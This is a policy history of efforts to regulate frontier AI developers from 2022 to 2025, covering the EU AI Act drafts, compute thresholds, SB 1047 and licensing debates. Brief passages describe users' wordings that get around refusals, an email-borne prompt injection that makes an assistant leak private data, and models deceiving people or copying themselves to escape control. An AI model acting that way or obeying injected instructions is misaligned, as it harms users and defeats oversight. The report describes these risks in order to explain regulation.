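# Regulating the development of the most advanced AI models: the fight over developers' legal duties, 2022 to 2025

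## What was to be regulated, who took part, and the order of events

OpenAI, a San Francisco company, released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Over the next three years, legislators in the European Union and several US states tried to impose legal duties, such as testing models for dangerous abilities or reporting serious accidents, on the companies that build the most capable AI models. Much of the industry resisted. The EU enacted its law in 2024, and California and New York followed in 2025. By then, President Trump was trying to limit state regulation of AI.

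The EU had already drafted an AI law, but with other products in mind. In April 2021 the European Commission, the EU's executive, had proposed an Artificial Intelligence Act that sorted AI by what people use it for. It would ban a few uses, put strict requirements on "high-risk" systems in sensitive areas such as hiring and policing, and leave most other uses largely unregulated. A chatbot fits badly into this scheme because customers can use it for many purposes, from writing essays to computer code and job references. ChatGPT's popularity surprised EU legislators, according to Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*. The Council, where the national governments sit, adopted its version of the Act six days after ChatGPT's launch. That version had clauses on "general purpose AI", but the governments left the hard questions for the Commission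 to settle later, according to *Byte by byte*, a late 2023 report by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying.

### Three names for nearly the same thing

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a computer adjusts during training on trillions of words of text until the model predicts the next word well. People usually use a model through a product (a "system" in EU terms), such as ChatGPT. The same model can also be used in both a tutoring program and a recruiter's screening tool.

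Researchers at Stanford University coined the term "foundation model" for a model trained on broad data that others can adapt to a wide range of tasks. The European Parliament largely took over their definition in 2023. The negotiators of the final Act preferred the term "general-purpose AI model". In the European Commission's text, *Article 3* defines this as a model of "significant generality" that can competently perform many distinct tasks and that others can build into their own products.

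"Frontier model", the usual term in the United States, describes a model's capabilities relative to those of other models. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) uses a common definition of frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". An unchanged model can therefore stop being a frontier model when better ones arrive, though it remains general-purpose.

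The EU's equivalent of a frontier model is a general-purpose AI model "with systemic risk". The main test is whether the model has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3 of the AI Act defines in almost the same words as Caputo's definition of the frontier. The European Commission mentions two such large-scale risks in its questions and answers on *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*: easier access to chemical and biological weapons, and the loss of human control over autonomous models. It adds that only a handful of companies currently develop these models. For practical purposes, a "frontier model" in Sacramento and a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" in Brussels are the same companies' products.

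### Developers, deployers and those in between

Suppose OpenAI trains a model, a small software firm builds a tool for screening job applications on top of it, and a bank uses the tool to sort applicants. OpenAI is the model's developer, which the AI Act calls a "provider". The software firm is a downstream provider, and the bank is a deployer. Each can prevent some harms but not others. Only OpenAI can inspect the training data and test the model before anyone else has it, but it may never learn that the bank is rejecting qualified people.

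The AI Act covers all three with two sets of rules, one for systems and one for models. The rules for systems vary with the context of use, so the screening tool falls under the strict requirements for high-risk systems. The rules for models apply to the developer however the model is eventually used, and to any developer that offers its model in the EU, whether it is based in California or France. After ChatGPT, most of the fighting in Brussels was over whether there should be rules for models at all, and which models they should cover.

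Two groups do not fit neatly into these roles. Many companies fine-tune someone else's model, training it a little further for a particular task. The European Commission treats them as developers in their own right only if the extra training takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The other group publishes its models' parameters so that anyone can run and change them. These open-weight models, which include Meta's Llama series, are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork if the licence is truly free. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk because, according to the Commission, users can more easily remove safety measures once the parameters are public.

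### Duties, codes and promises

A binding obligation is one that an authority or a court can enforce. Under the AI Act, the developer of any general-purpose model must document it, give the firms that build on it the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If the model has systemic risk, the developer must also evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. According to its guidelines of July 2025, the European Commission (2025) can demand information from a company that fails to comply, evaluate the model itself, have the company recall the model from the market, and fine the company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

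The EU's code of practice is a voluntary guide to how developers can meet those obligations. Independent experts drafted it, while around a thousand participants observed and commented. A company that doesn't sign still has all its legal duties and must show another way of meeting them. The Commission suggests that such a company compare its own measures with the code's, line by line, and warns that it may receive more requests for information. A signatory gets a simpler way to demonstrate compliance and perhaps a smaller fine for any violation, but no legal presumption that it has complied. Meta refused to sign, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported, but remained bound by the law.

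No law requires companies to keep a voluntary commitment. Seven US companies made safety promises at the White House in July 2023, and sixteen companies from several countries made more at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. A company that broke its promises risked its reputation, but no regulator could fine it for that alone.

The EU's duties for model developers became binding on 2 August 2025, but the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. Until then, it could not fine a developer for breaching them.

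### Measuring a model by its training

A law about the "most capable" models needs a test that a company can apply early, ideally before the model is finished. Legislators settled on the amount of computation used in training. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and for an ordinary large language model the Commission's guidelines give the usual estimate:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

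Here C is the training computation, P the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes roughly two, one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards from the error to find out how each parameter should change takes about four more.

Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, which is about the amount of text that Caputo reports for leading models in early 2025:

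6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This model used 63% of the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 training operations. The Commission allows estimates an error of 30%, and the total would still be below the threshold if it were 30% higher. The US threshold is 10^26, about 16 times what the model used. A model trained on the same text would need about 111 billion parameters to cross the European threshold and about 1.1 trillion to cross the American one.

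A developer can also calculate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds of use, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed actually achieved. One of the Commission's examples is a small model that took 370,000 chip-hours to train on Nvidia's H100 chips, or 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP if the chips ran at half their peak speed. At that rate, the 70-billion-parameter model would need about 3.5 million chip-hours.

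The total includes fine-tuning and the computation used to generate private training data, even samples the developer later throws away. It excludes safety testing, failed experiments, and the training of a large "parent" model whose outputs a developer uses to teach a smaller one. A capable small model can therefore stay under the threshold partly because the computation used to train its parent isn't counted.

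*Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) cites a report that the 10^25 figure was a compromise between 10^24 and 10^26, with the European Parliament and the Commission on opposite sides. Exceeding the figure only creates a presumption that a model belongs in the regulated class. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, the Commission can designate a smaller model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent, and the developer of a larger one can argue that its model doesn't belong. The American figure of 10^26 comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, but California's legislators kept the number.

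### How the laws pass

In the EU, the Commission proposes a law, the Council and the directly elected Parliament each amend it, and it passes only if both adopt the same text. The formal procedure allows three rounds, but more than 85% of laws pass in the first, according to the Council of the EU's *The ordinary legislative procedure*. *Understanding trilogue* (Del Monte, 2025) explains that informal contacts help speed up the process. Negotiators from the Parliament and the Council meet with the Commission in closed talks, called trilogues, and agree on a text before the final votes. The trilogues for the AI Act ran from June to December 2023. During those months governments could follow the drafts but the public could not, and some companies seem to have learned a good deal about them.

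A California bill starts in the state's Senate or its Assembly. Committees hear it and often change it, the full house votes, and the other house repeats the process. If the second house amends the text, the first must agree to the amendments. The governor can then sign the bill, veto it, or let it become law without a signature. He has 12 days to act for most of the year, but 30 for the hundreds of bills that arrive at the end of the session (Micheli, *CA Legislative Explainer*, 2024). Two thirds of both houses can override a veto. Bills can change heavily along the way. Chun and colleagues count ten major revisions of SB 1047, the California bill of 2024. New York's procedure is similar, except that the governor often negotiates further changes before agreeing to sign.

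Congress can displace state law (preemption) by passing a federal law. A president cannot do that alone. An executive order instructs federal agencies, and the next president can withdraw it.

### Chronology

Most of the European dates below are in the Council of the EU's *Timeline* and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2024).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 December 2022 | The EU Council adopts its negotiating text on the AI Act |
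| 14 June 2023 | The European Parliament adopts its own, with duties for developers of foundation models |
| 30 June 2023 | Some 150 European companies object in an open letter |
| 21 July 2023 | Seven US companies make voluntary commitments at the White House |
| 30 October 2023 | President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 |
| November 2023 | France, Germany and Italy oppose binding rules for foundation models |
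| 9 December 2023 | Council and Parliament reach a provisional agreement on the AI Act |
| February 2024 | State senator Scott Wiener introduces SB 1047 in California |
| 13 March 2024 | The European Parliament approves the final AI Act |
| 21 May 2024 | The Council approves it too; on the same day sixteen companies sign the Seoul commitments |
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| Late August 2024 | California's legislature passes SB 1047 |
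| 29 September 2024 | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047 |
| 20 January 2025 | President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 |
| 22 May 2025 | The US House of Representatives votes for a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws |
| June 2025 | New York's legislature passes the RAISE Act |
| 1 July 2025 | The US Senate strikes out the moratorium, 99 to 1 |
| 10 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the EU code of practice |
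| 2 August 2025 | The AI Act's duties for model developers begin to apply |
| 29 September 2025 | Governor Newsom signs SB 53, a disclosure law for frontier developers |
| 11 December 2025 | President Trump signs an executive order against state AI laws |

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later that December. In 2026 the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems, to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others, but did not change the 10^25 threshold for models.

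### The main positions

- Developers of the most capable models should have binding duties. The Parliament's lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, took this side in Brussels, as Senator Wiener did in California. Many civil-society groups wanted stricter rules than the Parliament's.
- The law should regulate uses and leave models alone. Microsoft and OpenAI argued for this in Brussels in 2022 and 2023, and Google for something close to it.
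- Heavy rules would crush Europe's own developers before they could catch up. France, Germany and Italy made this case, and so did people close to Mistral AI, a French start-up.
- The AI Act can stand, but its code or its timetable should change. This was the complaint of a number of European and American companies in 2025.
- Liability for developers would damage open release and small firms. Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed SB 1047 largely on this ground.
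- Companies should first have to disclose what they do about severe risks. Governor Newsom accepted a law of this kind a year after his veto, with support from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.
- One national rule should replace the state laws. The Trump administration, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz pressed for this in 2025.

Several companies appear in more than one place because their positions changed. In March 2023 Microsoft told the Commission that regulation should address the risk of applications rather than the technology. By 13 October, according to documents that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained, it was asking for the AI Act to cover foundation models, but only the most capable ones. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate hearing in May 2023 that the government should consider licensing powerful models. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which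 would not have required developers to get a licence.

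## The case for binding duties on developers

A developer can examine its model before anyone else and decides whether to release it. Supporters of binding duties based two arguments on this. People who feared a catastrophe wanted developers to look for dangerous abilities before release. People concerned with discrimination and consumer rights wanted developers to be responsible for faults that their customers can't see or fix. Both groups wanted enforceable law, but they had different AI models in mind.

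### Dangerous abilities

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) gave the fullest version of the safety argument. It proposed a system of standards, reporting and possibly licences. Some of the 24 authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, though authorship did not imply agreement with every claim. The proposal was aimed at models that could, for example, help a non-expert make a biological weapon, or deceive people and escape their control. Anderljung and colleagues did not think any existing model was that dangerous, but they wanted rules in place before one was.

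Supporters of binding duties thought waiting was risky because developers can't reliably predict what a model will be able to do. A model's average error falls smoothly as its developer adds computation and data, but particular skills, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Farsi, have seemed to appear suddenly. The paper acknowledges that other researchers doubt these jumps are real. Even without such jumps, a model's abilities would be hard to predict, because users discover more of them after release. Users found that a model solves more problems when they ask it to reason step by step, and that it does better still with a calculator or a search engine. Within months, customers may therefore be using a considerably more capable system than the one the developer tested.

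Safeguards don't fully prevent misuse. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding wordings that get around the refusals. An attacker can also hide instructions in an email so that an AI assistant reading the inbox sends the owner's private data to the attacker.

A company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, but nobody can recall a copy that the developer has published or a thief has taken. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the parameters of its LLaMA model, and within a week people had posted them online, against Meta's terms. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars at the time, but running one costs much less, so far more people can misuse such a model than can build one. Rules on how hospitals and banks use AI would not stop a criminal with his own copy. Anderljung and colleagues gave this as their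 main reason for regulating development as well as use.

If nobody can test a model exhaustively, a dangerous model may pass a compulsory test. Anderljung and colleagues conceded that the available tests were immature, and they wanted developers' duties to continue after release. A developer would repeat a lighter assessment regularly, perhaps every three months, and keep the ability to withdraw the model quickly. Developers cannot withdraw a model once its parameters are public, so Anderljung and colleagues wanted them to hold back potentially dangerous models from open release until it was safe.

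### Standards, reports and licences

Under their proposal, developers, independent experts and consumer representatives would first write safety standards, which governments could later make compulsory. Before releasing a model, a developer would test it for dangerous abilities and for whether it reliably does what people intend. Outside experts would check the tests, and the results would determine whether and how the model was released. An ability would count as dangerous only if it made harm significantly more likely than it would be without the model, so repeating information found in any library would not qualify.

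| Result of the assessment | Example | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that can answer some school biology questions | Releases it without extra restrictions |
| No severe risk found, but much uncertainty | An assistant that reads scientific literature as well as a person but has no new insights | Monitors it closely, perhaps for 12 months, and limits who may receive the parameters |
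| Severe risk in some uses | An assistant that helps to design vaccines but could also predict which pathogens would escape them | Adds safeguards, such as identity checks on customers and limits on fine-tuning |
| Severe risk that safeguards cannot contain | An assistant that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture | Keeps it unreleased, guards it against theft and considers deleting it |

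Governments would also need to know what developers were doing, through compulsory reports, audits and protection for whistleblowers. An authority could enforce the standards by fining companies that broke them. Licensing would go further by requiring companies to get permission in advance, as drug makers must before selling a medicine. The paper considered licences for training a model as well as for releasing it, since a thief could steal the model, or its developer could use it internally, before release. American law already takes a similar approach to experimental aircraft, requiring a special certificate even for test flights.

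Anderljung and colleagues would have reserved licences for the riskiest activities. They thought requiring licences for the systems of 2023 might burden developers out of proportion to the danger. They also had no settled legal definition of a frontier model. One option was a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, possibly more than any developer had used by then. A company that can afford so much computation can probably afford to comply. But better algorithms produce more capable models with the same computation, so a fixed threshold would exempt increasingly capable models. They suggested using a formula to lower the threshold as the technology improved.

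In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) assumed that developers are best placed to invent safety practices but have incentives that differ from the public interest, and that regulators lack expertise and information. They concluded that the law should begin with broad principles, such as a duty to make frontier systems safe and secure, and that regulators should closely supervise how each company meets them. Detailed rules could come later. This approach seems sensible for a young technology, but the regulator would have to learn its job from the companies it supervises.

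### Faults that deployers cannot repair

The fairness argument doesn't depend on the risk of a catastrophe. Suppose the bank's hiring tool from the earlier example ranks women lower than equally qualified men. The bank may notice that few women get through, but neither it nor the small firm that built the tool can repair the underlying model. If the law binds only the bank, it must pay for tests of a product it didn't make, stop using the tool, or accept liability for someone else's fault. Thousands of other customers of the same model have the same problem.

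Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023) argues against a proposal to leave foundation models to codes of conduct. The proposal would have shifted the costs of compliance and liability from the biggest AI companies to public agencies, small firms and other downstream users. Bias in one model could also spread to many services, including medical diagnosis, teaching and decisions about credit or social aid. Even a code described as mandatory would be unenforceable without sanctions.

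A model that passes every laboratory test for bias can still produce an unfair hiring tool at a bank, depending on who applies and how the bank's staff use the rankings. This supports dividing the duties between developer and bank, which doesn't require a licence. The developer would test and document the model and tell its customers about known faults, and the bank would check the results among its own applicants.

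The argument also applies to many more models. Models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP can discriminate too, and a modest model used in hundreds of hiring tools may treat more people unfairly than a huge one that few employers use. A law limited to frontier models would do little about discrimination, but a law covering every foundation model would bind many developers who pose no threat of catastrophe.

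### What the companies asked for

Sam Altman's request for licences came two months before the July 2023 paper, on 16 May, when he testified to a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses which rules they would make if they were in charge. In Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) of the hearing, Altman asked for:

- a new agency that would license any work above a certain level of capability, and could take the licence away;
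- safety standards with specific tests that a model must pass before release, such as whether it can copy itself and escape onto the internet;
- audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency.

Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted the licence to cover more powerful systems on the way to artificial general intelligence, not what existing models could do. Asked to define its scope, he said a threshold based on the amount of computation would be easiest, but would have to change as algorithms improved. He preferred a test of capability, such as whether a model can manipulate people's beliefs or help create novel biological agents. Start-ups, individual researchers and open-source projects below the threshold could continue under a different framework. By this standard, OpenAI's GPT-4, released that March, would probably not have needed a licence.

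Gary Marcus, a psychologist and AI researcher, wanted something stricter. He said a company should have to satisfy outside scientists that a product's benefits outweighed its harms before offering it to a hundred million people, much as drug companies must satisfy the Food and Drug Administration. Because the review depended on the number of users, it could have applied to products like ChatGPT immediately. IBM's Christina Montgomery preferred rules for particular uses and saw no need for a new agency, though she accepted that some tools might need a licence. Hirono doubted that rules for particular uses were enough, since the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud. She also couldn't yet imagine a licensing scheme that would cope with such a vast technology.

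Senator Lindsey Graham, a Republican, liked the idea of an agency that could put a company out of business by withdrawing its licence. The law firm Pillsbury listed Graham and three Democrats, Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker, as supporting a federal AI agency at the hearing.

Microsoft published its own plan, *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*, on 25 May. It had asked Brussels two months earlier to regulate only applications, but it now proposed separate rules for applications, models and the data centres that run them. The developer of a highly capable foundation model would need a licence, tell the government before large training runs, assess the risks and have the model tested before release. Data centres used for such models would also need licences. Microsoft meant these requirements for a small number of very advanced models, but it named no threshold and offered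 to help governments find one. OpenAI had privately lobbied in Brussels for lighter rules than the EU was considering, as Perrigo reported in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023).

### Licensing and the charge of capture

The subcommittee's leaders, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, took up the idea in a short framework on 8 September 2023. An independent oversight body would license, and could audit, companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. The framework gave GPT-4 as an example of a general-purpose model, so it would have covered a model already on the market. To hold a licence, a company would have to manage its risks, test models before deployment and report serious incidents. The senators also wanted people harmed by AI to be able to sue, and companies to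 be barred from using Section 230 as a defence. That law shields online platforms from liability for what their users post.

Critics argued that regulation would benefit the leading AI companies. The investor Marc Andreessen warned in June 2023 that some executives calling for regulation stood to gain a government-protected cartel. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whom Anderljung and colleagues thank for comments on their paper, argued in July that licensing would concentrate power because the public would get restricted products while a few companies kept the full models for themselves.

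Companies can capture a regulator without conspiring to do so. An agency that lacks experts must hire them from the leading companies or rely on those companies' advice, and it may then make their usual practices the conditions for a licence. A newcomer with a different method would have to meet a standard its rivals helped to write. Microsoft's offer to help define the threshold shows how early this could start.

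Anderljung and colleagues, who supported licensing, had listed regulatory capture and the centralisation of power among the possible drawbacks of their proposal. They suggested waiting periods before officials could move between the agency and the companies, input from academics and civil society, financial help for smaller developers, and action against abuses of market dominance. Their threshold, like Altman's, would also have exempted nearly everyone from licensing, including start-ups that build on another company's model.

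That is a good answer for small firms, but it does less for a company trying to become the next frontier developer, the rival an incumbent would most like to keep out. Such a company can pay for the tests, but it risks a delay or an unfavorable decision while its competitors are already selling. The remedies might reduce this risk, though no one has tried them on an AI licensing agency.

The Blumenthal–Hawley framework was an outline, and Congress never enacted a licensing regime. By May 2025 Altman had changed his mind, and he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI. His reversal weakens the claim that OpenAI had a settled plan to shut out rivals with licences, but it doesn't show what the company wanted in 2023.

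### A duty to report: Executive Order 14110

President Biden created some duties without a new law by signing Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order directed the Department of Commerce to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", meaning models with both civilian uses and serious security risks. Its examples of these risks, which resembled those in the July paper, were helping non-experts with chemical or biological weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception.

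Until the department wrote a more precise definition, the duty covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. A company had to report its training plans, who held the model's parameters, how it protected them, and the results of tests in which experts tried to make the model do harm. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations a second had to report the clusters too. Running at full speed, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in less than 12 days.

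The general threshold was 10^26 operations, above any system that existed when Schuett and colleagues were writing in 2024, so the duty was aimed at the next generation of models. It only required companies to inform the government. A company whose model did badly in the tests had to report this, but it did not need permission to release the model.

Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law from 1950, for authority. It lets the president direct parts of industry for national defence and demand information from companies about what they can produce. Anyone who wilfully refuses to provide the information risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. Some Republicans and industry groups objected that Congress had never meant the Act to be used to supervise software in general. The administration answered that the government can't judge what AI means for national defence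 without knowing what companies are building.

In January 2024 the White House announced that it had used the Defense Production Act to compel reports from AI developers. That September the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finalized the rule when the administration changed. President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025. Trump's White House called the order's requirements unnecessarily burdensome and a threat to American leadership in AI.

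## "Regulate uses, not models": the large US developers and the EU drafts up to June 2023

Before Sam Altman called for licences in the US Senate in May 2023, OpenAI had been asking EU officials not to put heavy duties on the models it already offered. In September 2022 it told them that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not a high-risk system "by itself", though people could put its abilities to high-risk uses. Microsoft and Google wanted much the same. They argued that a general model has no single purpose. The same model can translate a menu, summarise a report or rank job applicants, but only the ranking is likely to damage anyone's rights, and the developer didn't choose that use. Perrigo reported that they wanted the strictest requirements to fall on companies that explicitly set out to use AI for a high-risk purpose, not on the often larger companies that build the models.

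### The value-chain argument

EU officials use the term "value chain" for the series of companies between a model's training and its final use. The developers wanted the duties placed near the end of this chain for two reasons.

One argument was based on the design of the AI Act, which ties strict requirements to risky uses. If a model had to meet the rules for hiring tools because someone might use it for hiring, a translation service would face the same requirements as software that ranks job applicants. Ten industry associations made this argument in a joint statement, BSA's *A Balanced Approach to General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (September 2022). They included French, Czech, Lithuanian and Greek groups, so the position also had support in Europe.

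The other reason was that the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to keep assessing its risks, and a developer may not know who is using its model or for what. The US government made this argument in an informal paper to the EU in October 2022. American officials warned that compliance would be very burdensome for developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) and sometimes impossible, according to Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022).

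That is convincing for a developer that publishes its parameters and never hears from most of the people who download them, but less so for OpenAI. Customers reached GPT-3 through an interface to OpenAI's servers, and the company told the EU that this let it review sign-ups, monitor use and block repeated abuse. It examined proposed uses more closely in fields such as law, medicine and finance. It would not have supported using GPT-3 to decide who was eligible for a job, but might have supported using it to suggest wording for a job advertisement. To make such distinctions, OpenAI had to know a good deal about what its customers were building, though it still couldn't see how the applicants at a particular bank fared.

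### What the maker of a hiring tool can do alone

The small software firm that builds a hiring tool on OpenAI's model and sells it to a bank can meet some of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems on its own. For others, it needs information that only OpenAI has.

| Requirement for a high-risk system | What the software firm can do alone | What it needs from the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Manage risks | Work out how recruiters might misuse the rankings | Known faults of the model and the results of the developer's tests |
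| Use suitable data | Check the data it used for fine-tuning and testing | The sources of the original training data, and any checks for bias or gaps |
| Write technical documentation | Describe its own software | A description of the model's design and training |
| Keep records | Log each application and its ranking | The version of the model that produced the ranking |
| Inform the customer and allow human oversight | Write instructions and let a recruiter overrule the tool | The model's known limits |
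| Test accuracy and robustness | Test the finished tool on sample applications | Warning before the model changes |

The firm can submit the same application twice, once under a man's name and once under a woman's, and compare the rankings. If they differ, it can remove names before giving applications to the model. But the model may also respond to clues such as a women's college or a gap for maternity leave, and the firm can't retrain it. OpenAI could also update the model after the firm has finished its tests, which might change the rankings.

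The governments recognized part of this problem in their December 2022 text, which limited a provider's risk management to risks it could reasonably reduce through the design of its system or by providing technical information. This spares the software firm an impossible task, but if the developer has no duties either, nobody has to deal with a fault inside the model.

A defender of the companies' position could answer that the software firm should get what it needs by contract, and buy another model if OpenAI refuses. A bank might manage that, but a start-up choosing among a few large suppliers with standard terms probably couldn't. The argument is even weaker when a recruiter at the bank pastes applications directly into ChatGPT, with no software firm involved. The bank is then the only company that has chosen a high-risk use, and it knows even less about the model than the software firm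 did.

So the hiring example supports some duties for developers, but not treating every general model as a hiring tool. The EU drafts moved between these positions for two years.

### The drafts of 2021 and 2022

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 had no provision on general-purpose AI, as Lee and Chaudhry point out in *Obligations for general-purpose AI models*. It classified systems largely by their "intended purpose", an idea from product-safety law that works for a medical scanner, whose maker decides what it is for. Boine and Rolnick (2023) note in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* that GPT-3, which had no such purpose, had already come out in June 2020. They think the Commission kept to a plan from its white paper of February 2020, which reflected an earlier debate about statistical tools and biased data.

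The proposal also assumed that one company at a time would be responsible. If another company changed the purpose of a high-risk system, the second company became the provider and the first company's duties ended.

The Council then changed the text several times. A different country holds its presidency every six months and drafts the compromises.

In November 2021, Slovenia proposed a new Article 52a that was close to what the companies wanted. Under it, general-purpose systems had no intended purpose and so fell outside the Act, unless someone used them in a high-risk application. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) reproduces the explanation that came with the proposal.

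In May 2022, France deleted that article and extended the draft to general-purpose systems "which may be used as high risk AI systems", giving their providers some of the duties of a high-risk provider. Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022) shows that France justified the change as a fair sharing of responsibilities. The draft (Council of the EU, 2022) included open-source software in its definition of these systems.

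In autumn 2022, the Czech Republic left the detailed requirements to the Commission. In one of its drafts (Council of the EU, 2022), it told the Commission to consider the particular features of the value chain when writing the requirements.

### The Council's position of December 2022

The governments adopted their position on 6 December, set out in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022). It covered any general-purpose system that people might use as a high-risk system or as part of one, which in practice meant most language models. These systems would have to meet the requirements for high-risk AI, but only after the Commission had consulted, studied the likely effects and adopted an implementing act, a set of detailed rules that needs the involvement of the national governments. The Commission would have up to 18 months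 after the law entered into force to do this. If this text had entered into force on the same day as the final Act, the deadline would have been February 2026.

The Commission could adapt the requirements to what was technically feasible, so nobody could tell in 2022 how demanding they would be. The developer would check its own compliance, without an outside assessor, and keep its documentation for ten years. It would also have to cooperate with companies that built high-risk systems on its model and give them the information they needed, though its trade secrets would be protected.

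Article 4c exempted a developer from all these duties if its instructions excluded all high-risk uses. The developer had to exclude them in good faith, and the exclusion didn't count if the developer had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". A developer that learned of misuse on the market had to take proportionate steps to prevent more of it.

With the exemption, OpenAI could have avoided the duties by forbidding the use of its models in hiring tools. If the software firm built one anyway, OpenAI would have had to act once it found out, but wouldn't have owed the firm any documentation. The exemption would therefore have suited developers willing to give up high-risk customers, or at least to say they would.

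Campaigners and industry both disliked the result. Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* treated the postponement as a victory for lobbyists. BusinessEurope, which represents national employers' federations, complained that broad regulation of general-purpose AI still conflicted with the law's risk-based approach.

### OpenAI's White Paper

Three OpenAI employees first met Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022. According to the Commission's record, which Perrigo obtained, the employees worried that the law would classify general-purpose systems as high-risk and put more systems in that category by default. An official with direct knowledge of the contact told him that OpenAI feared overregulation but didn't explain what good regulation would look like.

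In September OpenAI sent the Commission and the Council a seven-page *White Paper on the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act*. In it, the company supported the Act's aims, described its own safeguards and asked for specific changes.

| What OpenAI asked for | Its reason | What had happened by June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the Article 4c exemption for developers that look for misuse and take reasonable steps against it | The draft rewarded developers for not looking | The Council kept its condition about misuse |
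| Drop an amendment making AI high-risk if its text could pass as human writing | It would cover GPT-3, and rules on labelling AI content were enough | Parliament's adopted text left it out |
| Allow safety updates without a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the law | Reassessment would delay improvements | Perrigo reported no change on this point |
| Limit the hiring and education categories to decisions about people | Drafting job descriptions or exam questions carries little risk | The Council exempted AI whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision |
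| Make it easy to add uses to the high-risk list and remove them | Risks change as AI develops | The Council let the Commission do both, and the Czech presidency had proposed removals before OpenAI wrote |

One of OpenAI's requests concerned misuse. Under the French draft of June 2022, a developer lost its exemption if it had "sufficient reasons" to expect misuse. OpenAI believed that it qualified for the exemption, but its continual study of misuse might supply those reasons and disqualify it, while a less careful rival that never looked would stay exempt. OpenAI was right that this gave developers an incentive not to look. But its replacement wording would have exempted a developer that knew of continuing misuse, as long as its precautions were reasonable. Nobody in the value chain except the misuser would then have been responsible for what those precautions failed to stop.

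OpenAI proposed a safeguard for safety updates. If an update later seemed to harm anyone's health, safety or rights, the company would have to reverse it and get a new assessment before trying again.

Perrigo published the White Paper on 20 June 2023, six days after Parliament's vote. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a network of digital-rights groups, told him that OpenAI "got what they asked for". Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital-rights group, read the paper as a request to trust companies to regulate themselves. He said an exemption added after September 2022 very much gave OpenAI what it wanted on AI that merely helps people make decisions. Both were judging drafts of the law, which was not agreed until six months later.

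OpenAI told TIME that policymakers had asked for the overview and that it had commented on the draft as it stood then. It said the Act had changed substantially since and that it still supported the EU's goal of safe AI. A spokesperson added that OpenAI had supported the late addition of foundation models as a separate category.

### From "high-risk" to Article 28b

The governments had settled their position within a week of ChatGPT's release, but Parliament was still writing its own. In March 2023 its lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed to classify as high-risk any AI system that could produce complex text without human oversight. This would have covered ChatGPT whatever people used it for. Axel Voss, a German conservative, objected that the proposal "would make numerous activities high-risk that are not risky at all", according to Corporate Europe Observatory.

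Voss had a point, since most people don't ask a chatbot to make hiring decisions. The companies pressed similar objections that month. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of Parliament, said that Microsoft's ethics staff wanted voluntary rather than compulsory commitments, and that OpenAI asked her for "flexibility". On 31 March OpenAI demonstrated ChatGPT's safety features to the Commission. Its staff said that the company learned by releasing models and adjusting them. They also said that it could instruct a model to refuse certain requests, such as those for instructions on making dangerous substances, though users could get around such refusals.

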